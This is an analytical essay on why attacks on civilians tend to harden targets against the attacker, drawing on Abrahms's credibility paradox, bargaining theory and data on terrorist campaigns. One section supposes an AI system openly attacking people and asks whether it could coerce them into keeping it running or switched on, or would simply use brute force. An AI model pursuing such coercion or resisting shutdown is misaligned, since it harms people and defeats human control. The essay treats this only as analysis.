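# Why attacks on civilians can unite targets against the attacker, and whether a hostile AI would meet the same response

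## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In August 1996, after twenty months of war with Chechen guerrillas, the Russian government agreed in the Khasavyurt accord to leave Chechnya, a North Caucasus republic that had declared independence five years earlier. About 70 per cent of Russians had opposed the war. In September 1999 three bombs at apartment buildings in Moscow and the southern city of Volgodonsk killed 229 civilians. Who planted them is still disputed, but the government blamed Chechens and most of the public agreed. Six months later 73 per cent of Russians wanted federal troops to advance into Chechnya, and 19 per cent wanted talks.

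The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, took this reversal as an instance of something general. The Chechens had wanted independence before the bombings and still wanted it afterwards. Russians, however, had changed their minds about what the Chechens were after. The explanation runs in five steps:

1. An attacker kills or injures civilians in order to win something from their government.
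2. The target's people and leaders look at the damage and conclude that the attacker wants to destroy their society, whatever it says it wants.
3. They stop believing that a concession would end the violence.
4. They close ranks and refuse to concede.
5. The attacker ends up with less than it could have had by other means.

Abrahms takes the second step from correspondent inference, a theory in social psychology that observers infer an actor's purpose from the effects of its actions. He applies the argument to attackers with limited aims. If an attacker does intend to destroy its target, the target has good reason to refuse concessions, so misreading isn't needed to explain the refusal. The fifth step is the hardest to check because researchers can count the concessions an attacker won but can only estimate what it would have won by striking soldiers instead, or by not striking at all.

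### Coercion, brute force and assurance

The argument assumes that the attacker is trying to coerce. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), separated coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, so the victim's consent does not matter. Coercion uses threats or limited harm to make the victim choose to comply. Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A policeman can knock a man out without his help, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman needs a painful hold that eases when the man walks.

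Coercion and brute force can look alike to their victims. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Soldiers who hunted them down to exterminate them used brute force, and soldiers who raided their villages to make them behave used coercion, but the pain and loss might have looked much the same either way. A population that has just lost people to a bomb has to guess whether the attacker wants to coerce it or exterminate it, and according to Abrahms it guesses extermination.

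A coercive threat also includes an assurance, an often unspoken promise by the attacker that the harm will stop if the target complies. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also believes that he will not be shot if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop.

Someone making a threat to deter can fairly easily assure the target that it will be safe if it complies, because each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots makes that promise more believable. Assurance is much harder when the threat is meant to make the target do something, which Schelling called compellence. The harm usually starts before the target complies, so the target must trust that it will stop afterwards and that the attacker won't then demand more. Schelling thought that only a long record of kept promises could show this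 in advance. A group that bombs a country to make it withdraw its troops is practising compellence, and it seldom has such a record. Abrahms wrote in *Insurgency vs. terrorism*, an openDemocracy article for general readers, that countries rarely know much about terrorists until after an attack.

### The bargaining range and the attacker's aims

Coercion requires a possible deal as well as a believable promise. Schelling observed that if one side's pain were the other's greatest delight, the two would go on hurting each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon formalized this idea as the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides would prefer to continued fighting.

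Suppose that A and B dispute a territory, and that a settlement would give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fought, A would win with probability p, and the war would do damage worth a to A and b to B, both greater than zero. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A does better than war with any settlement in which x is greater than p − a, and B does better with any in which x is less than p + b. Every x between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. The width of this range is a + b, the total damage from the war. Since war always does some damage, the range always exists.

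Fearon illustrates it with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. The result assumes that the fight has some true odds, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the players can divide the thing in dispute.

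With the same numbers, a target that gives up $40 for peace and keeps $60 has twice what it could expect from fighting, provided the peace holds. But if the attacker takes the $40 and then fights for the rest, at the same odds and the same cost, the target can expect only $10. If the target puts the chance of a renewed attack above 60 per cent, it does better to fight at once, even though the settlement lies well inside the bargaining range. Powell (2006) calls such difficulties commitment problems, and points to disputes over things that themselves change the balance of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where a concession strengthens the side that receives it.

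Whether a bargaining range exists depends on the attacker's aims. Limited aims would leave the target's society and political system standing, while maximalist aims would destroy or transform its society, political system or values. Abrahms codes groups by whether their demands concern territory or ideology. A group has limited aims if it wants to evict a foreign army or win land for self-determination, and maximalist aims if it wants to impose a new political system on a country or annihilate it for its values. A state has little to bargain over with a group that wants it gone. Some groups are hard to classify. A few want to break off relations between two countries, and the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group, have said both that they want to destroy Israel and that they want only a state in the West Bank and Gaza.

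The argument depends on the aims that the target infers, which may differ from both the attacker's announced aims and its real ones. Abrahms treats a group's announced aims as a generally reliable guide to its real ones, so a target that infers something worse seems mistaken. But Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), describe Hamas as seeking first to drive Israel out of the occupied territories and then to overthrow it. A target is right to treat such a group's territorial demand as a first step. Abrahms himself allows that violent groups may take up larger aims once they have achieved smaller ones.

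### Terrorism, guerrilla war and the dispute over what works

Around 2000, many political scientists thought that attacks on civilians work. Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, collected the suicide attacks of 1980 to 2001 and argued that they had become more common because terrorists had "learned that it pays". In his account, the attacker is too weak to conquer anything, so it can only inflict pain, and the expectation of more pain pushes the government to concede. According to Abrahms, David Lake adapted Fearon's bargaining model to argue that terrorism makes a group more capable relative to its target and so gets the group a better bargain. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter opened their article with "Terrorism often works." They explained this as costly signalling, in which a weak group must show by its acts how far it will go because nobody would believe its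 words alone.

Pape thought suicide campaigns might make a state more willing to give up modest goals, but were unlikely to make it abandon interests tied to its physical security or national wealth. He and his critic therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Abrahms replied in the next issue of the journal that had published Kydd and Walter's article. He compared what 28 groups on the US State Department's terrorist list said they wanted with what they got. He found three successes in 42 objectives and credited all three to groups that mostly attacked military targets. Abrahms (2012) wrote that scholarly opinion had swung back, with several studies now contending that terrorism does not work.

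Some of this dispute is about words. Kydd and Walter define terrorism as violence against civilians by non-state actors for political goals. Abrahms defines guerrilla war as a non-state group's campaign mostly against military and diplomatic targets, including the police. Many groups attack both kinds of target, so he calls a group civilian-centric when its attacks on civilian targets outnumber those on military and diplomatic ones. Pape defines terrorism by the intention to frighten an audience, and his count includes attacks on soldiers. Even Kydd and Walter give the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut as their first proof that terrorism works, though it fits their own definition poorly because the targets were troops. Abrahms also counts the peacekeepers' departure from Lebanon as a success, but for a guerrilla group.

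Abrahms holds that people see an attack on soldiers as a protest against a policy, and that the government may drop the policy once the harm from keeping it outweighs the benefits. This leads to a testable prediction that two groups could make the same demand and do comparable harm, but get different responses because one attacked soldiers and the other attacked civilians.

### Rallying and hardening

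The fourth step, in which the target closes ranks and refuses to concede, combines two reactions that can occur separately. A rally effect is a rise in support for leaders or institutions after an attack or crisis, while hardening is a fall in the target's willingness to make concessions. Leaders can become more popular while they soften. In the spring of 1996, Boris Yeltsin's approval rating climbed from 21 to 52 per cent as he moved towards talks with the Chechens. That rise was not a rally effect, because it did not follow an attack on civilians, but it suggests that a leader's poll numbers should not be treated as a measure of how the public feels about a settlement.

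People can harden against an attacker without believing that it means to destroy them. In the $100 example, the target refuses because it expects a second demand, which could be as modest as the first. A government may also refuse to avoid encouraging other groups to try the same thing. Or people may want revenge, which Schelling called one of the few satisfactions available in the excitement and fatigue of war. So a study which finds that bombings make voters less willing to concede supports the fourth step but provides little evidence about the second.

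Hardening sometimes serves the attacker. Kydd and Walter list five strategies of terrorism, and two of them depend on a hostile response. A group that uses provocation wants the government to retaliate indiscriminately and so drive the population to support the group. A spoiler attacks to wreck a peace settlement. Both get what they want when the target unites against them and breaks off talks. The last step of the chain therefore holds only for attackers who want a concession.

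### An AI as the attacker

If an AI system openly attacked people, would they conclude that it meant to destroy them, unite against it, and refuse every bargain, even one that would leave both sides better off than a fight?

How much their refusal mattered would depend on whether the AI had to use coercion or could rely on brute force, a distinction Schelling drew. An AI that still needed people to do something, such as keep its machines running or leave it switched on, would have to coerce them or trade with them, and a population that refused to deal with it could seriously hinder it. An AI that could take what it wanted by brute force would not need anyone's consent, so human unity would matter only as far as it helped people fight back.

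People might also infer purpose differently when the attacker is an AI. Abrahms takes from the psychologists the point that observers draw no conclusion about an actor's aims when they do not see the act as intentional. People who saw an AI's attack as a malfunction, or as the work of whoever built or hijacked it, might therefore never infer the AI's aims from the damage. People who knew nothing about the system except the damage it had done might make that inference faster than they would with a human group, which has a history and a spokesman.

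No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Records of armed campaigns and of bombing by states show whether attackers who hit civilians win fewer concessions, but not what the targets believed in between. The histories of Russia, the United States and Israel after attacks provide evidence of some of those beliefs, but too much else was changing in each country to attribute the whole shift to the attacks. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly varying the violence in a story and asking respondents what the attacker wants and whether they would concede, though respondents are in a very different position from a government under attack. Polls from before and after real attacks can distinguish rallying behind leaders from hardening against concessions if they include questions about both. They cover the second step only if they also include questions about what the attacker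 wants.

The most direct evidence about AI is how people have reacted to harmful acts by existing systems, which bears on whether they see a purpose in a machine's actions. The later steps of the argument, from seeing a purpose to refusing a bargain, rest mostly on cases with human attackers and on how closely an AI seems to resemble an armed group to the people it attacks.

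## Theory: how violence can undo the promise to stop

People often infer what someone wanted from the results of their actions. The psychologist Fritz Heider, who founded the study of how people explain behaviour, described people as "naïve psychologists" with a practical need to simplify and predict what others will do. In his laboratory experiments, participants tended to explain behaviour by the actor's character and neglect the circumstances.

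Heider did not explain how an observer infers a particular motive from a particular act. In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed correspondent inference theory to explain this. Jones gave the example of a boy who sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. An act has high correspondence when observers infer the motive directly from the effect, and low correspondence when they think the act was an accident or that circumstances drove the person to it. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* gives the example of onlookers who see someone behave aggressively and have to decide whether that person is hostile by nature or was responding to a provocation.

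Abrahms argues that attacks on civilians have extremely high correspondence, meaning that people infer the attacker's goals from the effects of the attacks. People in the target country see deaths, fear, a government that could not protect them, a weaker economy and shrinking civil liberties, and conclude that the attacker wanted all of this. They give little weight to outside causes such as an occupation or poverty, even when the attacker names one.

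This account has a gap, because an action can have more than one effect. Closing a door can also stop a draught, so the boy has to pick out quiet as the effect that matters. A bombing causes damage, but it also puts the group's demand in the news and makes a policy harder for the government to maintain. An observer who focused on those other effects could use the same rule and infer a limited aim. Correspondent inference therefore yields Abrahms's result only if the target focuses on the damage. He lists that focus among the criteria a case must meet to support his theory, so he has to find it in each case.

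He makes a more cautious claim about the inference than the word "misreading" suggests. He repeats the psychologists' warning that observers can assign the wrong motive, and their point that a wrong inference still affects how the observer treats the actor. He also says the public of a target country need not be in a state of "false consciousness". Dozens of experiments had supported attribution theories by 2006, but he notes that few researchers had applied them outside the laboratory, and fewer still to relations between countries.

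### The credibility paradox

In *The Credibility Paradox* (2013), Abrahms set this psychology against bargaining theory. His abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013), presents terrorism's poor record as a puzzle for the view that violence wins concessions by making threats believable.

His solution is that one act can strengthen a coercer's threat while weakening the assurance that goes with it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes him as saying that a challenger's escalation "can subtract credibility from his promise". He attributes this to a mental shortcut, the Correspondence of Means and Ends bias, by which people "confound the extreme means of the challenger with his presumed ends".

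A little algebra shows when the loss outweighs the gain. Suppose that conceding costs the target c, and that punishment, if it comes, costs P. The target thinks that punishment will follow with probability t if it refuses and with probability a if it complies. A high t means a believable threat, and a high a means an unbelievable assurance. By refusing, the target expects to lose tP. By complying, it loses c for certain and expects to lose another aP. It does better to comply when

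c + aP < tP, or equivalently c < (t − a)P.

Suppose P is 100 and c is 30, and at first t is 0.6 and a is 0.2. Then (t − a)P is 40, which is more than 30, so the target complies. It expects to lose 50 by complying and 60 by refusing. Now the group bombs a market. Hardly anyone still doubts the threat, so t rises to 0.85. But people also come to think that the bombs will probably continue even if they comply, so a rises to 0.6. Now (t − a)P is only 25. The target is more afraid than before, but it refuses because it expects to lose 85 by refusing and 90 by complying.

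So violence helps a coercer only when it raises t by more than it raises a. This claim is narrower than "terrorism does not work" because it allows for attacks that succeed. It also explains how a group might lose even though its demand is acceptable. In a Russian poll after the 1999 apartment bombings, 71 per cent supported the idea of trading land for peace, so they could accept c, but they objected to a because they thought the Chechens could not be trusted to keep such a bargain. When the pollsters asked why they distrusted the Chechens, the most common answer was the terrorist acts.

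The severity of the threat matters too. If the group in the example could inflict a loss of 200, then with t at 0.85 and a at 0.6 the right-hand side would be 50, and the target would concede to an attacker it mostly distrusted. The political scientist Reid Pauly studies this problem among states in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). In his book *The Art of Coercion*, he argues that assurances need not be perfect, because targets accept a bigger risk of unconditional harm to escape a more severe punishment. In 2003, with American troops in neighbouring Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had offered it assurances. The concession was partial, since Iran moved the programme towards activities it could more easily deny, and it then tentatively sought an assurance.

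Once a is as large as t, no punishment is severe enough to make the target comply, since the target suffers just as much after complying. Pauly quotes the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped for speaking the truth, for lying and for staying silent, and who therefore says what he likes. Saddam Hussein described a similar position to his advisers in the 1990s, telling them that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

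### Bias or sound inference

The target may not be making a mistake when it uses this shortcut, although Abrahms calls it a bias. Suppose that 20 per cent of the groups that threaten a country have maximalist aims and the other 80 per cent have limited ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of the maximalist groups attack civilians, but only 10 per cent of those with limited aims do.

Out of 100 groups, 20 are then maximalist, and 12 of them attack civilians. The other 80 have limited aims, and 8 of them attack civilians, so 12 of the 20 groups that attack civilians are maximalist. Someone who knows only these figures should raise their estimate of the chance that a group is maximalist from 20 per cent to 60 per cent once it attacks civilians. This inference follows from maximalist groups attacking civilians more often than groups with limited aims do, and it doesn't require a mental shortcut.

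If maximalist groups always attack again after a concession and limited ones always stop, then a in the compliance condition is the chance that the group is maximalist. The rise in that chance from 20 to 60 per cent is therefore the same rise in a, from 0.2 to 0.6, that turned a willing target into an unwilling one. A government could reason correctly at every step from the bombing to the refusal.

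The announced demand would not help the target much in judging whether the group's aims are limited, because a maximalist group that expected a concession to weaken its enemy would also announce a limited demand. Kydd and Walter's point that nobody believes a weak group's words alone applies to its promises as well as its threats.

If both kinds of group attacked civilians equally often, the target could learn nothing about a group's aims from an attack. Suppose 30 per cent of each kind attack. Then 6 maximalist groups and 24 limited ones attack, and the chance that an attacker is maximalist is 6 in 30, or 20 per cent, the same as before. Any rise in the target's suspicion would be bias, and it would harm the target. With a still at 0.2 and t at 0.85, the right-hand side of the condition is 65, so the target ought to accept a demand that means a loss of 30. Attacks on soldiers may be close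 to this case. If limited and maximalist groups attack soldiers about equally often, such attacks make the threat more believable without revealing the group's aims. Abrahms's prediction that targets are more receptive to guerrilla groups would then hold even if targets were perfectly rational.

Between the two cases, whether the target should concede depends on the share of limited groups that attack civilians, which nobody knows well. If that share were 20 per cent instead of 10, the chance that an attacker was maximalist would be 12 in 28, about 43 per cent. The right-hand side would then be about 42, and the target should concede.

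Maximalist groups seem to have more reason to attack civilians, because they never expect to settle with the target country and so don't need its trust afterwards. Young's *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* finds the pattern plausible from a "casual look" at groups that use terrorism. Its supporting examples include al-Qaeda, which wants a global caliphate, and Hamas, which wants all the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean. The sole exception it gives is the Army of God, an American group whose members have bombed and shot people in order to end legal abortion, an aim that about a fifth of Americans shared in the poll Young cites. But the other three of its five supporting examples, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the Kurdish PKK and the Basque group ETA, each wanted their own state, which is a limited aim by the definition Abrahms uses. Those three count against the pattern if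 the question is whether attackers want to destroy their targets.

A group with limited aims may also attack civilians, because it is too weak to reach soldiers or because its leaders have lost control of the people who choose the targets. The more common such groups are, the less anyone can infer about a group's aims from its attacks on civilians.

To separate bias from sound inference, researchers would need to know how often groups with each kind of aim attack civilians, and then compare the change in belief those figures justify with the change people actually make. They would have to establish the groups' aims from evidence other than the attacks, such as internal papers or what groups did after they got what they had asked for. If the figures justify a rise in suspicion from 20 to 60 per cent, a target whose suspicion rises to 60 is reasoning well, but one whose suspicion rises to 95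 is overreacting. Experiments that keep a group's demand fixed and vary its violence can show that beliefs change, but without those figures they cannot show that beliefs change too much. For a new kind of attacker, such as an AI system, researchers would have no past cases to count.

Attacks that fail by chance could also show whether people infer a group's aims from the effects of its violence. Suppose people with the same intentions plant identical bombs in two identical stations, and one bomb fails to explode because of a faulty wire. A careful observer who knows about the wire would infer the same aims in both cases, while someone who reads aims from effects would infer much worse aims from the bomb that exploded. If public beliefs about a group's aims followed the death toll even when everybody knew that luck had decided it, that would be strong evidence for the process Jones and Davis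 described.

### Power, restraint and the fear of the next demand

Cebul and colleagues reach a result much like the credibility paradox without any psychology, starting from the target's judgements of the threat and of the assurance. They study states, and particularly why the United States so often fails to get its way by threats despite having the strongest armed forces in the world. Pauly collects three estimates of how often American threats have succeeded: 18, 29 and 31 per cent.

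In their theory, a state that would probably win a war is more willing to start one, so its threats are easier to believe. For the same reason, it can more easily come back with another demand next year, so its assurances are harder to believe. Greater power therefore raises both t and a in the compliance condition, and whether the challenger gains depends on which rises more. Cebul and colleagues leave this open, but they point out that if the target already believes the threat, the threat can't become much more believable, while the assurance can still become much less believable. A group that has bombed a city several times is probably in that position, so further bombs can hardly raise t but may keep raising a.

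A powerful challenger can make its assurances more credible by building what they call a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping the agreements that its threats produce and making no further demands of those who complied. They give two reasons why this should work. A challenger that may have to coerce others in future has reason to keep its promises, because breaking them would destroy a useful reputation. Its record is also evidence of its aims, because a state that passed up earlier chances to press its advantage probably does not want everything. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then tied Germany into a web of treaties. In their view, this delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades.

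They expect restraint to improve the assurance without weakening the threat, and they tested this and the effects of power in a survey experiment on Americans. If they are right, a coercer can both frighten and reassure its target.

Their two objections to Abrahms follow from this. The first is that his paradox ties the two kinds of credibility together, so that any escalation that strengthens the threat must weaken the assurance. The second is that he attributes the result to a psychological quirk when ordinary strategic reasoning would explain it. The second objection seems stronger.

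Abrahms wrote only that escalation "can" weaken the promise, and in a comment under Young's post he limited the paradox to "specified conditions". This is compatible with some attacks strengthening the threat more than they weaken the promise. Cebul and colleagues have shown that targets could refuse for strategic reasons, but real targets may still refuse because of bias.

Their theory also fits awkwardly with armed groups, which are nearly always much weaker than the governments they attack. If power makes assurances hard to believe, a small group's assurances ought to be fairly believable, because it could not enforce a second demand. Cebul and colleagues say it is an open question whether weakness is enough or whether weak challengers also need a reputation for restraint. Most armed groups have had no chance to earn one, since a group can keep a bargain only after someone has made one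 with it.

States have also inferred each other's aims from acts other than attacks on civilians. In October 1950, American forces in Korea crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North from South. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, quoted by Cebul and colleagues, the crossing convinced Mao Zedong that the United States had aggressive intentions, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint and brought China into the war.

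A target can also distrust an assurance without thinking badly of the coercer's aims. Pauly gives three reasons. First, the coercer may have several demands backed by the same punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. South Africa's government saw no point in giving up its nuclear programme in the 1980s because it expected the sanctions against apartheid to continue. Second, there may be several coercers, and a deal with one does not bind the others. Third, a concession can reveal something that invites new threats, as when a state admits to a weapons programme that its enemies had only suspected. The second problem is common with armed movements. A leader who sincerely wants to stop may be unable to stop a splinter group, so the target has to allow for the splinter group's bombs when it estimates a.

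Pauly thinks coercers can reduce each of these fears. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear programme. They kept potential spoilers out of the talks and showed him how much they already knew. Qaddafi still worried that they would disarm him and attack anyway, but he was reassured enough to accept the deal. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple him.

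Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) explains the resistance of weak states differently. States usually make demands of much weaker opponents, yet these demands often fail. Sechser argues that a target that gives in damages its reputation, because others learn that it yields. A challenger could compensate for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate this damage, so they offer too little and the target refuses.

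Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin feared a German attack on Leningrad and made limited demands: a naval base at Hankö, a border further from the city and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and repeatedly asking the Finns whether they would perhaps give up this island. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland ceded more than Stalin had first asked for. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

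Finland's refusal fits Sechser's account, but it fits fear of the next demand equally well. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Sechser argues that weak states resist to look tough and so face fewer demands later. Cebul and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and so keeps what it has for as long as it can. Sechser also found in a later study that targets resist more when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before or can project its power over a distance. All three make further demands more likely, but he acknowledged that his data could not prove that distrust was the cause.

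He adds that challengers choose how much to ask for, and stronger ones tend to ask for more, which complicates every comparison of strong and weak coercers. A powerful state may fail because it demanded too much, without any loss of trust. The same could happen to an armed group that raises its demands after a successful attack. In the condition, c would rise, and an observer who assumed that the demand had stayed the same would mistake this for distrust.

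### Other reasons to refuse

Several explanations for why targets refuse to concede don't require them to infer anything about the attacker's aims. A commenter on Young's post listed many of them, and in most of those, an attack gives the target more to lose by conceding than it had before.

A government may refuse to concede to one group because a concession would encourage later attacks by others. Cebul and colleagues note that the United States maintains a strict reputation for not negotiating with armed groups that take its citizens hostage. This policy makes sense even when the government fully believes that a particular group would release the hostages and go home. But Treisman (2004) showed with a formal model that when a government's resources are limited, fighting the first challenger can weaken the government so much that a second one attacks. Appeasing the first would have saved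 enough resources to deter the second.

An attack can also make voters see a concession as surrender, so a leader who thinks the deal is good for the country may still refuse it for fear of losing office. In that case the relevant c is the leader's own, which can rise sharply while the country's stays the same.

Anger or a settled unwillingness to reward violence can lead people to refuse a deal that they would have accepted a week earlier. In the ultimatum game, which economists use in experiments, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Yet people quite often reject offers they think unfairly low, giving up money to deny the other player an unfair gain. The experiments show that people can refuse a profitable deal even when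 they are not responding to violence or fearing a second demand. They do not measure how much people would give up when refusing could bring further bombings.

An attack can also make refusal less risky for a government. The attackers may reveal information that helps the police find them, and a government that expects to catch the rest of the group has less to fear from refusing. This lowers t or P in the condition. The reader who made this point also suggested that governments may gain politically by denying concessions to terrorists.

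All of these lead the target to refuse, so we can't distinguish them by counting concessions. They differ in what should make the target willing to concede again.

| Why the target refuses | Effect on the condition | What should make it willing again |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks the attacker wants to destroy it | a rises | Good evidence that the aims are limited |
| It expects more demands of the same kind | a rises | A record of kept bargains |
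| It wants to deter other groups | c rises | A secret concession |
| Its leaders fear the voters | c rises for the leaders | A secret concession, or an election safely past |
| Its people are angry | c rises | Time, or punishment of the attackers |
| Its people will not reward violence | c rises | Giving the same thing to someone who has not used violence |
| It expects to defeat the attacker soon | t or P falls | A failed campaign against the group |

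Some of these tests overlap. A government that concedes in secret may be hiding the concession from its voters, other armed groups or both, and evidence of limited aims might calm people's anger as well as their fear. But a poll would separate the explanations based on a from those based on c by asking people whether they would grant the demand if they were certain the violence would stop.

Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, suggest that an armed group's violence can sometimes work for its supporters even when the government refuses the group's own demands. Their model has a government, an armed group and a wider population that supports the group with money, shelter and recruits. The supporters want a moderate change in policy and the group wants a much larger one. Moderate supporters may even prefer an extreme group, because it is willing to fight with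 less support. The government could concede enough to satisfy the supporters, who would then withdraw their help, making the group easier to defeat.

They examined two groups that most scholars count as failures: Hamas and the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group during the conflict in Northern Ireland. In both cases they found that the government sometimes made concessions that satisfied supporters but not the group, and that support and violence then fell. If this happens often, a target can correctly believe that the attacker is maximalist and still bargain with its supporters. But the target has to see the supporters as separate from the group and want to deal with them. If it infers from a bombing that a whole people wants to destroy it, it will see nobody to bargain with.

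## Records of armed campaigns and of bombing by states

If attacks on civilians make an attacker's promises harder to believe, groups that mostly attack civilians should win less than groups that mostly attack soldiers. Several researchers have tested this by recording, for a set of campaigns, what each attacker demanded, whom it attacked and what it got.

### Three successes in 42 objectives

For his 2006 study, Abrahms drew 28 groups from the State Department's list of those designated since 2001, to avoid favouring groups famous for winning. These groups had been around long enough to win something. On average they had been active since 1978, and only four had formed after 1990. He took their aims from standard reference works and counted 42 in all, because several groups had more than one.

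He graded each outcome as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither success nor failure. He also gave the groups the benefit of the doubt by crediting every success to their violence, even if a peace process might have helped, and by not marking a group down when its attacks provoked a response that set back its cause.

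The three successes make up 7 per cent of the objectives, or 17 per cent if the four limited successes are included. Abrahms compares this with economic sanctions, which few people think are very effective, and cites a study that put their success rate at 34 per cent. The states that impose sanctions are much stronger than any group on the list, but he argues that if groups fail because they are weak, coercion is still unlikely to work for them.

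Success depended partly on the aim. Groups achieved 3 of 8 territorial objectives and none of 22 maximalist ones. The first total includes one limited success, while the second leaves out three. Excluding limited successes from both totals gives 3 of 7 and 0 of 22, and including them in both gives 3 of 8 and 0 of 25, so a consistent count changes little.

Abrahms put more weight on whom the groups attacked. He sorted them with an incident database kept by RAND, an American research institute, and found that civilian-centric groups had never achieved a policy objective. His list of aims, targets and outcomes makes it possible to separate the influence of the target from that of the aim:

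| Type of aim | Successes by civilian-centric groups | Successes by groups that mostly attacked military targets |
|---|---|---|
| Limited (territorial) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Maximalist | 0 of 18 | 0 of 7 |
| Other | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 |

No group of either kind achieved a maximalist aim or one of the "other" aims, such as breaking off relations between two countries, so those 34 objectives cannot show whether the choice of target matters. The remaining eight objectives were territorial. If the choice of target made no difference and the three successes fell among those eight at random, all three would go to groups that mostly attacked military targets in 10 of 56 possible arrangements, or 18 per cent of the time.

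Two of the three successes also belong to the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, which forced out multinational peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli troops in 2000. Seven groups had a territorial aim, and four of those mostly attacked military targets. Both successful groups were among those four, which fits the theory. But two groups picked at random from the seven would both come from those four 29 per cent of the time, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

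The third success, which Abrahms counts as partial, is the Tamil Tigers' control of parts of northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990. It is a poor example of coercion because the Tigers held this land with their own fighters, which is closer to brute force. By 2009 the Sri Lankan army had taken it all back.

The word "never" holds only if limited successes are excluded. If they count, groups that mostly attacked military targets achieved 4 of 14 objectives, and groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved 3 of 28. Those three are al-Qaeda's aim of expelling American forces from the Persian Gulf and the aim of a state in historic Palestine, counted once each for Hamas and Islamic Jihad.

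The sorting rule also puts a group that makes 49 per cent of its attacks on civilians in the same category as a group that never attacks them. The Tamil Tigers count as a group that mostly attacked military targets, yet in 1996 they killed about 90 people with a truck bomb at the Central Bank in Colombo. The data can't show whether attacks like that one helped the Tigers, harmed them or made no difference.

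A list of groups that were active in 2001 also leaves out any group that won and disbanded earlier. The Irgun, a Jewish armed group in British-ruled Palestine, may be one example. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) repeats the argument that the Irgun's terrorist attacks brought Britain to negotiate and then to withdraw. But the list omits groups that lost and vanished too, so it is hard to know which way the omissions bias the result.

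Much of Abrahms's disagreement with Pape is about what counts as a victory. Pape credited 6 of 11 suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 with significant policy changes. He counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, and the release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997 as another. Abrahms objects that the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167 per cent over the same period. He also objects that 10 of the 11 campaigns targeted only three countries.

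Abrahms also left out publicity, because he was studying the effect on the target country. He thinks terrorism often wins attention. In 1974, two years after the attack on Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics, the UN General Assembly invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to speak. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a scholarly review, similarly suggests that terrorism is largely ineffective at winning political change but could often count as a success if its purpose is to communicate.

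### Larger samples

The 2006 study included only three successes, so more cases were needed. In *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited*, Abrahms (2012) compared 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups and found that those directed at civilians were significantly less effective. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, attacks on civilians were the strongest explanation of failure even after Abrahms allowed for both sides' capacity and the scale of the aims. He left out groups fighting long civil wars of attrition because he considers them a different phenomenon.

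Abrahms (2013), in a reply to the political scientist Peter Krause, adds that counts by RAND and by the scholar Audrey Cronin suggest that his estimates of terrorist success were, if anything, too high. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), he writes that hardly any of the thousands of terrorist groups since about 1970 have won their political demands by attacking civilians. People often cite the 2004 Madrid bombings, after which Spain withdrew its troops from Iraq, as an exception. The high failure rate means little without a comparison, however, because most small groups with large demands probably fail whatever they attack.

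Hostage-takings let researchers study single bargains closely, because kidnappers usually make a specific demand and the outcome follows fairly soon. In *Does Terrorism Pay?*, Abrahms and Gottfried (2016) tried to avoid the flaws they saw in earlier studies, and found no evidence that terrorism helps a group get what it demands. Ben Solomon reported in the *Jerusalem Post* article *Does terrorism work?* that they found killing civilians or captives "significantly lowers the likelihood of bargaining success".

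The credibility paradox would explain this. A kidnapper who kills some captives has fewer to hand back and makes people doubt that the rest will be returned. But the refusal may also lead to the killing, as when a kidnapper kills captives because a deadline has passed and the government has not paid.

Abrahms and Gottfried also found that governments were more willing to make deals over prisoners or money than over political demands. The 2006 study deliberately left out campaigns that sought only prisoners or money, the demands on which governments seem most willing to give way.

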